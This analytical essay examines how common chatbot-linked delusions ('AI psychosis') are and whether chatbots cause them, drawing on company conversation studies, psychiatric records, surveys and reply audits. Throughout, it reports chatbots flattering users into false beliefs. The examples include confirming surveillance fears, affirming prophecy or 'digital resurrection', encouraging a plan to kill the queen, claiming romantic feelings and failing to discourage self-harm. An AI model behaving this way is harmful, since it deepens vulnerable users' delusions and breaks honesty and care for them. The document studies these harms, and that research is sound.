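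The extra 90 diagnoses are not necessarily just an artefact. Alexander thinks the exemption for shared beliefs exists partly to spare psychiatrists from calling a religion mad, but that it also reflects a real difference. Someone whose friends all believe in demon attacks can share the belief and otherwise live normally, while someone who believes it alone may lose friends over it. But a shared belief can be far more dangerous than a private one, as at Jonestown, where most of the people who died would probably not have qualified as delusional.

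The count can also miss private beliefs. Alexander has a relative, happily married and retired from a successful business, who has his own theory of evolution based on quantum mechanics. He had the theory before chatbots, and they seem to have helped him return to it after years away. No clinic will record him because he functions perfectly well.

A fairer comparison would count consequences that don't depend on how many other people hold the belief, such as lost jobs, broken marriages, money spent and sleepless nights. Researchers could apply the same list to a QAnon follower, a cult member and a chatbot user. Hospital admissions are less suitable, because relatives and doctors may be slower to intervene when they have heard the belief before.

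### When the figure answers back

The McGill Office for Science and Society's *A Journey into “AI Psychosis”* quotes two Swedish researchers on the main difference between chatbots and older media: "books and films do not converse." Conversation changes several things at once, and research on media figures covers some of these changes better than others.

Research on attachment to media figures covers *reply* a little, since influencers answer comments and talk to viewers during live streams. Li and colleagues found a stronger correlation with outcomes for the feeling of interaction (0.56) than for the lasting bond (0.22), which might suggest that reply matters. But most of the studies of interaction measured well-being, which had the strongest correlations of any outcome, and that may explain the difference. Occasional answers from an influencer also can't show what months of continuous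 conversation would do. An older precedent outside broadcasting is ELIZA, a program the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s that mostly turned users' statements back into questions. He was alarmed at how quickly ordinary people came to feel a connection with it.

Studies of one-way media can't measure the effect of a chatbot's memory of its user. A presenter knows nothing about the viewer, but a chatbot may bring up something the user mentioned months ago and has since forgotten. The McGill article suggests that this can make the chatbot feel like a psychic. Randomized trials of AI companions could test the effect directly by varying how much the chatbot remembers.

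The same studies are nearly as uninformative about *exclusivity*. Millions of people hear the same broadcast, so a viewer who thinks the newsreader is sending him messages can ask someone else what they heard. Fans can also talk to one another. Nobody else hears a chatbot conversation unless the user shares it, and the chatbot may become the user's only confidant. Research on celebrities has no equivalent because celebrities, by definition, have a wide audience.

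Media research can show the effects of *agreement* when people choose a host who shares their views, but not when the figure agrees with an idea the user had a minute ago. Erotomania, the delusion that someone, often a famous stranger, is in love with the patient, illustrates the difference. A man who believes that a newsreader loves him has to find evidence in her choice of necklace or a glance at the camera. A companion chatbot can tell him that it loves him, and answer when he asks whether that is true.

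## Counting AI-linked cases and setting them against base rates

Nobody has a full count of AI-linked cases. The available figures come from companies that search their users' conversations, from psychiatric records, from a support group's web form and from a survey of a blog's readers. They count different things in different people. Three of them happen to be close to 0.07%, which makes them look more consistent than they are.

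### Signs of psychosis in ChatGPT conversations

The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that around 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. Au Yeung and colleagues, who still relied on the figure in August 2026, note that nobody outside OpenAI has validated it and that it can't distinguish AI-associated delusions from other psychosis. The estimate could therefore include someone who has heard voices for ten years and mentions them to ChatGPT.

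Masley cites world totals of 24 million people with schizophrenia and 40 million with bipolar disorder, together 0.8% of the population. If ChatGPT's users were typical, 6.4 million of them had one of these illnesses, more than eleven times the number OpenAI counted. Most would have been well that week or would not have mentioned their symptoms. OpenAI could therefore have found 0.07% whether ChatGPT had made half of those people worse or had never affected anyone's sanity.

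False positives are a further problem, because very few conversations contain these signs. OpenAI compares its search to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 0.02% of users really show signs of psychosis or mania, and the system catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 180 real cases and 500 other people, or 0.068% of users in all. OpenAI's post gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.07% consists of false positives.

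OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* reported that roughly three million users showed signs of serious mental health emergencies, which is the total from adding the three percentages. But OpenAI says in a footnote that the groups overlap, so the number of different people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to about three million. The total also includes emotional attachment, which is not an emergency in the way that psychosis is.

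There is no good way to tell whether the rate has risen or fallen. In early 2025, when a series of updates made ChatGPT much more flattering, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company wasn't yet searching conversations for this kind of distress, so it had no earlier figure for comparison. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users but no new rate. By December the number of users had passed 1.2 billion, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. At the old rate of 0.07%, that would be 840,000 people, but the rate may not be the same for newer models and newer users. OpenAI also warned in 2025 that its later measurements might not be comparable.

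### Potential and actualized distortion in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest. The stronger model classified 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140, as having severe "reality distortion potential".

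Distortion is *potential* when a conversation could lead the user to believe something false, whether or not it did. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. The doctor could mislead the patient, but most doctors don't. Distortion is *actualized* when the user takes on the false belief. The main sign is that the user acts on it, as some users did after Claude confirmed a conspiracy theory. Sharma and colleagues found actualized distortion in about 720 conversations, or 0.048% of the total (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%).

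The researchers looked for actualized distortion in moderate conversations as well as severe ones, so the 63% obtained by dividing 0.048 by 0.076 is not the share of severe conversations that ended in a false belief. Many of the 720 may have been only moderate. The 0.048% is also probably too low, since the data miss users who act on a false belief and never mention it to Claude.

The rating model's errors could make the figures too high or too low. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and that percentage includes any conversations that a person rated moderate and the model rated severe. If 2% of all conversations were moderate and the model rated one in 50 of those as severe, these errors alone would account for 0.04% of conversations, about half of the severe figure.

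Neither percentage is a rate of delusion. Some of the severe conversations resemble the reported cases. Over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, Claude told users they were right that they were under surveillance, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN", or agreed that they were prophets. But the severe category also includes invented information, and the most common subject across the moderate and severe conversations was what some other person thinks or feels. A user whom Claude has wrongly convinced that her boyfriend is a narcissist may make a bad decision without being close to psychosis. Most often, users sought out the distortion and built on it themselves, which fits both Masley's view of who drives these conversations and the loop of suspicion and confirmation that Dohnány and colleagues describe.

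The rate depends on what people use the chatbot for. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential of any kind (the study also rated whether users handed over moral judgements and personal decisions). The rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A companion chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude could therefore have a much higher overall rate.

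The number of severe conversations can also differ from the number of people affected. If 1,000 users have ten conversations each and eight of the 10,000 are severe, between one and eight users could be affected. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential, but many of those could come from the same users day after day. Rating each conversation separately also misses slow change. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some users drift into delusion over days or weeks, and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Thirty mildly flattering conversations might do more damage than one severe one, but none of the thirty would be counted in the 0.076% rated as having severe potential.

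### Psychiatric records in Denmark

Clinical records have a clear advantage over conversation data because a professional has met the patient. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital, and two colleagues. They searched more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region. Their search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings they got by asking ChatGPT how people usually mistype its name.

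The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. The most common problem was worse delusions, with 11 cases. Six patients had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five with eating disorders had used a chatbot to fixate on calories. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or having company when they were lonely. The notes don't show that any of the 32 would otherwise have got worse, so these can't be counted as cases of averted harm.

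The 38 patients are 30% of those whose notes mention a chatbot, 0.07% of all the patients and less than 0.003% of the region's 1.4 million residents. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, says the notes came from 1.5 million people, which makes the rate about 28 times lower than among patients. He also writes that chatbot use "caused harm" in the 38 cases, although the researchers say they can't show causation and that the patients might have got worse anyway.

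The most useful denominator would be the number of patients who used chatbots, but nobody recorded it. It must be far higher than the 126 patients (0.23%) whose notes mention chatbots, because staff didn't routinely ask about them and the notes mostly cover patients who happened to bring them up. If 20% of the patients had used one, there were about 10,800 users, and the 38 cases would be 0.35% of them. Even that could be too low, because the 38 include only cases that someone wrote down. Østergaard calls them "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Notes describing possible harm became more common over the period, but he thinks this was partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. Lee (2026) reports in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* that a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee found 28 cases among 215,712 patients, or 0.013%.

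Missing cases make the number of AI-linked cases, A in the formula for marginal risk, too low, but the harm caused by AI may still be smaller than the records suggest, because some of those cases would have happened without it. The study found 38 cases. If the notes missed nine in ten, the true number would be 380. If 95% of those would have happened anyway, AI would have added 19, half as many as the study found.

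### Reports to a support group

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that chatbots have harmed them or their relatives, began collecting accounts through its website in August 2025. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 185 usable reports received by early February 2026. Of these, 95 came from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Delusions were present in 102 reports (55%), and 50 of those described a chatbot supporting the belief. Four relatives or friends reported a suicide.

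These are the most detailed accounts of serious harm, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because everyone who filled in the form already thought that a chatbot had done harm and had found a group that agreed. Langone's survey of former cult members has the same bias. Morrin and colleagues say that their study doesn't estimate how common such harm is or determine whether chatbots caused it.

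Even the number of delusions is uncertain. Two raters with clinical experience agreed on whether a report described a delusion in 71% of the 185 cases, and a third rater settled the other 54 or so. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.52, a moderate score on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The accounts were short and often didn't say how firmly the person held the belief or whether they could be talked out of it. A different third rater could easily have arrived at 85 delusions or 120.

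The form for relatives and friends didn't ask about psychiatric diagnoses, so the fact that only 32% of reports mention an earlier one doesn't show that most of these people were healthy before. Among people who reported their own case, 55% mentioned an earlier diagnosis, although only 8% had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder.

The most suggestive finding is that in the 86 reports that give a month and year, the harm mostly began in the second and third quarters of 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT began to remember past conversations. The timing is consistent with those changes having caused many of the cases.

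Masley's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's weekly users roughly doubled at about that time. Twice as many users should produce about twice as many cases even if the product stays the same. A fivefold rise in cases would leave a factor of 2.5 unexplained, but the reports can't show how much cases really rose. The form opened in August 2025, when problems from that spring and summer were fresh in people's minds. Someone who had a similar experience in 2023 would have been less likely to look for a support group, and someone who fell ill in January 2026 had only weeks to report it. Reports could therefore show a similar peak even if the rate of harm stayed constant.

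### A survey of friends and relatives

Scott Alexander tried to avoid this kind of self-selection by asking readers of Astral Codex Ten to take a survey without telling them its subject. The main question was whether anyone close to the respondent had shown signs of AI psychosis, where "close" meant the respondents themselves, their family, their co-workers and their 100 closest friends. Of the 4,156 people who responded, 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases. Alexander assumed that family and co-workers came to about 50 people, which makes 150 contacts per respondent and 623,400 in total, or about one reported case per 8,100 contacts. He treated this as a yearly rate, since he reasoned that chatbots had been popular for only about a year, and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

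To check the assumption of 150 contacts per respondent, he tested the method on two traits whose frequency is known. Respondents' answers implied that 0.3% of their contacts had an identical twin, against a true figure of 0.4%, and that 1.2% were called Michael, against 1.3% in the United States. This is good evidence that people can count such contacts and that 150 is about right.

It is weaker evidence about psychosis. Respondents know which of their friends are called Michael, but people hide delusions, and Alexander says his estimate covers only cases bad enough for friends to notice. False reports also matter much more for something this rare. If one respondent in 100 wrongly reported an eccentric friend, that would add about 42 false cases, more than half of the 77. The same error rate would barely change the count of about 7,500 Michaels. Readers of a blog about AI and psychiatry are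 also unusual, though Alexander expects their friends and relatives to be less so.

He then read the respondents' descriptions. Of the 66 that were clear enough to classify, six didn't seem to describe psychosis, for example because the person only treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. He sorted the other 60 into four groups.

| Group | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness before using AI | 19 | 32% |
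| No earlier psychosis, but a major risk factor such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 | 32% |
| No known risk factor, and now has odd beliefs but functions mostly normally | 16 | 27% |
| No known risk factor, and now fully psychotic | 6 | 10% |

Alexander's strict definition counts the last group, which gives about one case per 100,000 people a year. With only six cases, chance alone could put the figure between about 0.4 and 2.

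The groups describe people's histories, which don't settle whether AI added the harm, so the strict rate isn't necessarily the harm AI adds. If, without AI, everyone in the first group would still have fallen ill again and nobody else would have developed their beliefs, AI would have added 41 of the 60 cases, or about seven per 100,000 people a year on the loose definition. The strict figure could also be too high, because respondents mentioned only the risk factors they knew about and thought of. Some of the six may have had a family history or a drug habit that their friends didn't know about.

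Even the strict rate is hard to check against official statistics. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International Incidence of Psychotic Disorders*, combined studies from many countries and found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. One additional case per 100,000 would raise that by about 4%. Rates vary far more than that from place to place, so a hospital could see all of Alexander's strict cases without noticing a change in admissions.

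### A billion users and 10,000 believers

In June 2025, Masley asked how many cases there should be if chatbots had no effect. He started from a published estimate that 25% to 39% of people with schizophrenia and 15% to 22% of people with bipolar disorder have religious delusions. Applied to the number of people with each disorder worldwide, these rates give between 12 and 18 million people. He used the higher figure, which is one person in 444. If a billion people use chatbots every week and are typical of humanity, about 2.25 million of them are prone to religious delusions.

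He compared this with the number of people who believe that a chatbot is God. An article he was answering had estimated tens of thousands, and he assumed 10,000, or one in 100,000 weekly users. On that assumption, there were 225 vulnerable users for every believer. He concluded that thousands of such cases are unsurprising and no reason to blame the technology. As a comparison, he mentioned a woman with a religious delusion about Monster Energy drinks, which had sold around 22 billion cans.

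The first half of that conclusion is well supported. Starting from 12 million people instead of 18 million would still leave 1.5 million vulnerable users. Keeping the 18 million but assuming that people with these illnesses are only a tenth as likely as others to use chatbots would leave 225,000, still far more than 10,000. Newspapers could find tragic stories about users of a product this popular even if it were harmless, so the existence of such stories is very weak evidence that chatbots cause delusions.

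The second half doesn't follow, because the calculation doesn't include chatbots' effect on their users. Suppose that 1% of the 2.25 million vulnerable users, or 22,500 people, would have an episode of religious delusion this year without chatbots. Chatbots might add no cases, with 10,000 of those 22,500 people fixing on a chatbot instead of a preacher or a television. Or all 22,500 might fall ill as before, while chatbots push another 10,000 people into delusions they would never otherwise have had. Masley's figures of 2.25 million vulnerable users and 10,000 believers would be the same in both cases. A third possibility is that the same 22,500 people fall ill, but the 10,000 who talk to chatbots stay ill for twice as long.

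The 10,000 figure is also weak. Masley acknowledges that nobody has good numbers, and the figure covers only people who think a chatbot is God. Among the Human Line Project reports with delusions, 46% involved a belief that the AI was conscious, but only 18% had a religious theme, and others concerned supposed scientific discoveries or persecution. Including everyone with any of these beliefs would raise the figure, but it would also raise the number of people prone to such beliefs.

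### Rates per week, per conversation, per patient and per year

The table gives all figures as cases per 100,000. It omits the Human Line Project reports because they have no denominator.

| Source | Rate per 100,000 | Out of | Period | What counts as a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 70 | Weekly users | One week | Possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| OpenAI | 10 | Messages | Not stated | The same signs |
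| Sharma and colleagues | 76 | Conversations | About a week | Severe potential for false beliefs |
| Sharma and colleagues | 48 | Conversations | About a week | Signs that the user adopted a false belief |
| Danish records, from Petrova | 70 | Psychiatric patients | 34 months | A note suggesting that a chatbot did harm |
| Astral Codex Ten, loose definition | 10 | People | One year | AI psychosis that a friend noticed |
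| Astral Codex Ten, strict definition | 1 | People | One year | The same, fully psychotic with no known risk factor |
| Masley | 1 | Weekly users | At one time | Belief that a chatbot is God (assumed) |

Three of the rates fall between 70 and 76 by coincidence. The Danish study found 70 cases per 100,000 over almost three years among people who were already ill, while OpenAI found 70 per 100,000 among ordinary users in a single week. The two OpenAI rates come from the same analysis and differ sevenfold only because one counts users and the other counts messages.

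Combining rates with different periods produces much larger errors. Multiplying OpenAI's weekly figure of 560,000 users by 52 gives 29 million a year, but that total counts a person who is ill all year 52 times. It also includes everyone with signs of psychosis or mania, whether or not AI contributed. Alexander's loose rate, applied to the same 800 million users, gives 80,000 new cases a year. Comparing the two totals could wrongly suggest that friends notice fewer than one case in 300.

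Comparing the two estimates requires converting new cases per year into the number of people ill at any one time, by multiplying by how long an episode lasts. The median was four months in the 84 Human Line Project reports that give a duration. If that were typical, 80,000 new cases a year would mean about 27,000 people ill in any given week, or 5% of the 560,000. OpenAI and Alexander could then both be right, provided that the other 95% were false positives or people whose symptoms were unrelated to AI. If episodes lasted a year on average, the AI-linked share would be 14%.

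## Judging whether AI caused an individual case

Doctors who suspect that a drug has made a patient ill ask whether the symptoms began after the patient took the drug, eased when the patient stopped (de-challenge), and returned when the patient started again (re-challenge). Hammad, Afsar and colleagues (2023), in *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, rank a positive re-challenge among the strongest evidence in drug safety. De-challenge is weaker evidence because some illnesses come and go by themselves. It also can't be interpreted properly if the patient received treatment for the symptoms at the same time.

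The evidence on amphetamine comes close to this standard. In experiments in the late 1960s and early 1970s, volunteers given high doses became psychotic within hours or days and recovered within days of stopping, according to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026). It would be unethical to try to make volunteers psychotic with a chatbot, so doctors have to judge from what happened to the patient.

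### The test applied to Ms. A

Ms. A came to believe that she could talk to her dead brother through ChatGPT. She fell ill after using the chatbot, recovered, and relapsed after using it again. The case report by Pierre and colleagues shows that much else also changed during that time.

| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Relapse three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | All-night use of GPT-4o, which encouraged her belief | Use not reported | Extensive use of GPT-5, which gave little encouragement |
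| Methylphenidate (a stimulant) | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it |
| Venlafaxine (an antidepressant) | Taking it | Tapered | Taking it |
| Antipsychotic | None | Three in turn | Stopped |
| Sleep | A 36-hour deficit from being on call, then another sleepless night | A sedative when needed | Short of sleep after air travel |

Her chatbot use and her sleep loss both came before the delusions. Her recovery does little to identify the cause, because the doctors changed three kinds of medication at once. The relapse is a confounded re-challenge, since she had also gone back to the stimulant and the antidepressant and was no longer protected by the antipsychotic. She also seems to have used ChatGPT for some time after leaving hospital without becoming psychotic, until the journey made her lose sleep. Sleep loss fits the timing of both episodes better than anything else in the table.

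But ChatGPT may have caused some of that sleep loss. Hammad and colleagues warn against treating a step in the causal chain as a rival explanation. If a drug raises a patient's blood pressure and the patient then has a heart attack, the high blood pressure doesn't rule out the drug as a cause. Ms. A's 36-hour sleep deficit came from her job, so it is a rival explanation. She spent the following night talking to ChatGPT, and if she would otherwise have slept, the sleep she lost that night is part of the chatbot's effect.

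Pierre and colleagues see evidence on both sides. The second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which suggests that its involvement may have been coincidental. After reading the logs from before the first episode, however, they were convinced that it had helped form the delusion. ChatGPT told her that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life" and listed traces of her brother's online presence. These replies are good evidence of where the details of her belief came from, but much weaker evidence that she would have stayed well without them, particularly as her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder.

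A second published case has the same difficulty. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose drug use could explain the episode by itself. The chatbot also appeared to contradict medical advice, which could have made the illness worse whatever started it.

Other risk factors don't rule out the chatbot as a cause. Nielsen and Osler point out that even post-traumatic stress disorder and drug-induced psychosis seem to require some predisposition as well as the trauma or the drug. They use this to argue that the term "AI-induced psychosis" makes causation sound too simple. Sleep loss and a chatbot could likewise both have been necessary for an episode, in which case removing either would have prevented it.

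### Four roles in 28 patients

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) tried to classify cases systematically in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. In their Vanderbilt records search, they kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI. Of these 73 patients, 17 had used chatbots for neutral purposes, such as finding recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. The researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of the other 28.

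They sorted these 28 patients using the scheme of Torous and his co-authors. The scheme describes what the chatbot did, so its categories only roughly match the kinds of harm in an estimate of marginal risk.

| Role of the chatbot | Patients | Most likely harm | When it would be something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst: sets off symptoms in a previously healthy person | 3 | Added | Displaced, and perhaps intensified, if the person would have fallen ill later |
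| Amplifier: worsens existing symptoms by validating distorted ideas | 18 | Intensified | Added, if the person would otherwise have avoided a relapse |
| Co-author: develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 | Added, if the user acts on it | Displaced, if the user would have acted anyway |
| Object: becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 | Displaced | Intensified, if using the chatbot feeds the delusion |

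One patient fit none of the roles. Torous illustrated the co-author role to the Harvard Gazette with a different case, a British teenager who broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the queen. A chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin and encouraged his plan. He might have become ill without the chatbot (displaced harm) even if he would not have broken in without it (added harm).

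Of the 28 patients, 17 (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode. AI was an amplifier in 18 cases (64.3%) and a catalyst in only three (10.7%). Only ten patients fell outside the amplifier group, so at least seven of the first-episode patients were in it. A first-episode patient can be in the amplifier group because a first episode is often not the first sign of illness. Schizophrenia, for example, usually follows a prodromal period, in which milder symptoms appear months or years before the diagnosis.

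The classification of those seven or more patients depends heavily on how the roles are defined. Bergson and colleagues required only existing symptoms for the amplifier role. Torous told the Harvard Gazette that an amplifier worsens the symptoms of someone with a documented history of psychosis or delusions, which a person in a first episode would not normally have. He used "catalyst" for someone with no previous psychotic illness. Applying his definitions could move several patients from amplifier to catalyst, and so from intensified harm to added harm.

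First episodes were much less common among the neutral users (3 of 17) and the patients with delusions about AI but no documented use (8 of 28). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in early psychosis may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots. Alternatively, doctors may take a fuller history from new patients and so hear about the chatbot. The timing of the cases is also hard to interpret. Staff documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period covers 23 of the roughly 40 months searched, and chatbots had many more users by then.

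Any estimate of the displacement share from these ratings depends on how many patients would have been ill without a chatbot. If everyone in the amplifier and object groups would have been, the share is 24 out of 27, or 89%. If a third of the amplifier patients would have stayed well, it drops to 67%. We can't tell from the notes which figure is closer to the truth.

After reading about AI psychosis in the news, Torous expected a wave of patients but did not see one. He considers catalyst cases very rare. Nielsen and Osler argue that hospitals should be seeing many more cases if chatbots could cause psychosis in people with no predisposition. This is a reasonable argument against a large effect, but not against one as small as Scott Alexander's strict estimate.

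### Nineteen people and 390,447 messages

Hospital notes seldom record what a chatbot wrote before the patient's beliefs changed. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) draws on 390,447 chat messages from 19 people who had become delusional while using chatbots. Most of them came to the study through the Human Line Project, a support group, or through media contacts. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which describes similar material, nine of 19 participants had pseudoscientific theories, such as ones about faster-than-light travel, and nine discussed whether the AI was sentient.

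A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. These labels are rough. When three people checked a sample, the majority rejected the label for about a third of the user messages that had it.

Mehta and colleagues then treated each delusional message as a push that makes later delusional messages more likely and fades with every turn. Pushes in quick succession add up. For a user's message, the calculation is:

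Log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + (chatbot-to-user strength × faded total of the chatbot's delusional messages) + (user-to-user strength × faded total of the user's own)

A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages, bringing the total to four paths of influence. The half-life of an influence is the number of turns the influenced person or chatbot takes before the effect falls by half.

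| Path | Strength of one push (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot to user (reinforcement) | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to chatbot (mirroring) | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| User to user (entrenchment) | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to chatbot (self-consistency) | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

In percentages rather than log-odds, a typical user in this sample had about a 5% chance of sending a delusional message when there had been no recent ones. A single delusional message from the chatbot raised that to about 15% at first and 8% one turn later. A delusional message from the user raised the chatbot's chance of sending one from 7% to 96%, but this fell to 21% after one turn. Users influenced the chatbot more strongly, but its influence on them lasted longer.

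The largest accumulated influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to continue whatever the user wrote next. Sycophancy, the usual explanation, may therefore not be the only cause, because a chatbot could also keep a delusion going by staying consistent with its own earlier mistakes. If the chatbot doesn't remember past conversations, starting a new one might help more than arguing in the old one.

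Mehta and colleagues tested whether chatbots influenced users at all by removing the chatbot-to-user path from the model and fitting it again. This version matches the sceptics' view that users drive their own delusions and chatbots only echo them. It fitted much worse than the full model, with a test statistic of 2,988, when anything above about 8 would have been statistically significant.

This is evidence of Granger causality, which means that the chatbot's past messages improve predictions of the user's next one, even after allowing for the user's own past messages. Such prediction is necessary for causal influence but not sufficient, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it. Suppose a user is becoming manic and hints at a special mission, but the hint is too vague to be labelled. The chatbot spells the mission out, and the user, now more unwell, announces it in the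 next message. The chatbot's message came first and predicts the user's, but rising mania could explain both messages.

The labelling could also create part of the link. The language model labelled each message with the three preceding messages as context, so it might have labelled "yes, go on" as delusional after a delusional reply and as harmless after a recipe. That would make users look more responsive to the chatbot than they were.

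The sample is a bigger limitation than the statistics. All 19 people had severe episodes and gave their conversations to a study of harm. If a thousand other users got equally wild replies and dismissed them, none of them would be in the data. The estimate of the chatbot's influence on users therefore applies to people who had severe episodes, and may be far too high for everyone else. Hundreds of thousands of messages can't correct this, since they still come from 19 people. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge both the sampling and statistical limitations, and say the experiment that would settle the matter would be unethical.

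### Testing the chatbot without a user

Researchers can ethically experiment on the chatbot. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers changed a single message early in an escalation and regenerated the chatbot's next reply. The reply was less concerning when they made the user's message calmer, and also when they replaced the chatbot's previous reply with a safer one. The second result is causal evidence that the chatbot tends to stay consistent with its own earlier replies, which Mehta and colleagues could only infer from timing.

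In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts, mostly of about 20 messages, from real chatbot conversations of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. At each user message, they gave another model the conversation so far and asked it to reply. A language model then scored the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm.

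The rate of delusional behaviour was 86.2% in the original conversations, 50.3% when the researchers ran GPT-4o again, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but the researchers had picked excerpts where the chatbot behaved badly, and a second attempt at those will usually go better. The fairer comparison is therefore between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large difference. Newer models did not always do better, since GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than GPT-4o, scored 32.3%.

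The rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added another 350 earlier messages before the excerpt. A test on short excerpts could therefore miss failures that occur in long conversations, where most of the reported cases developed.

Another test, published in JAMA Psychiatry, used single prompts. *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that researchers gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length and wording, and two clinicians rated the replies. For the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic prompts. For GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, they were nine times higher. These ratios of odds are larger than the corresponding ratios of percentages. For example,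 if 3% of replies to neutral prompts were poor, odds 43 times higher would mean that 57% of replies to psychotic prompts were poor, which is 19 times as many. Some difference is inevitable, because it is hard to answer a neutral statement badly.

Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, simulated users by giving a language model five Reddit posts by a real person and having it imitate that person through 34 turns with a chatbot. Some of the 1,166 people in the main group had posted about paranoia or hearing voices, and others about feeling detached from reality. Delusion-related language increased over the conversation in simulations of this group and stayed level or declined in simulations of people who didn't discuss mental health. The increase was much smaller when the chatbot adjusted its replies to the current level of such language.

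The researchers rightly make no clinical claims, because their score measures how much a text resembles posts from forums about psychosis-like experiences rather than posts from forums about topics like cooking. The simulated user is also a language model, and might drift towards stranger language in any long conversation that started with strange material. A useful check would be to have the same simulated users talk to an imitation of a sensible friend.

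None of these tests shows that a bad reply harms anyone. For that to happen, a user has to believe the reply and do something she otherwise wouldn't have done. A man who is already certain that he is under surveillance may not become more certain when a chatbot agrees with him. Good replies don't guarantee protection either. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion, the obvious response, often doesn't work, and a user who meets resistance can open a different chatbot. A model that halves the number of bad replies might therefore prevent far fewer than half of the harms. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) goes further by measuring people's beliefs. A popular chatbot's default replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth, although misplaced confidence is much less serious than psychosis.

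### Comparing people who fell ill with people who didn't

Linking chatbot replies to psychosis requires comparing people who became ill with people who stayed well. A case-control study would start with patients in a first psychotic episode, find similar people without psychosis and compare the two groups' earlier chatbot use. This works well for rare illnesses because researchers don't have to wait for new cases to develop. But patients looking for an explanation may remember their chatbot use better than healthy people do, so dated chat logs would be more reliable than interviews.

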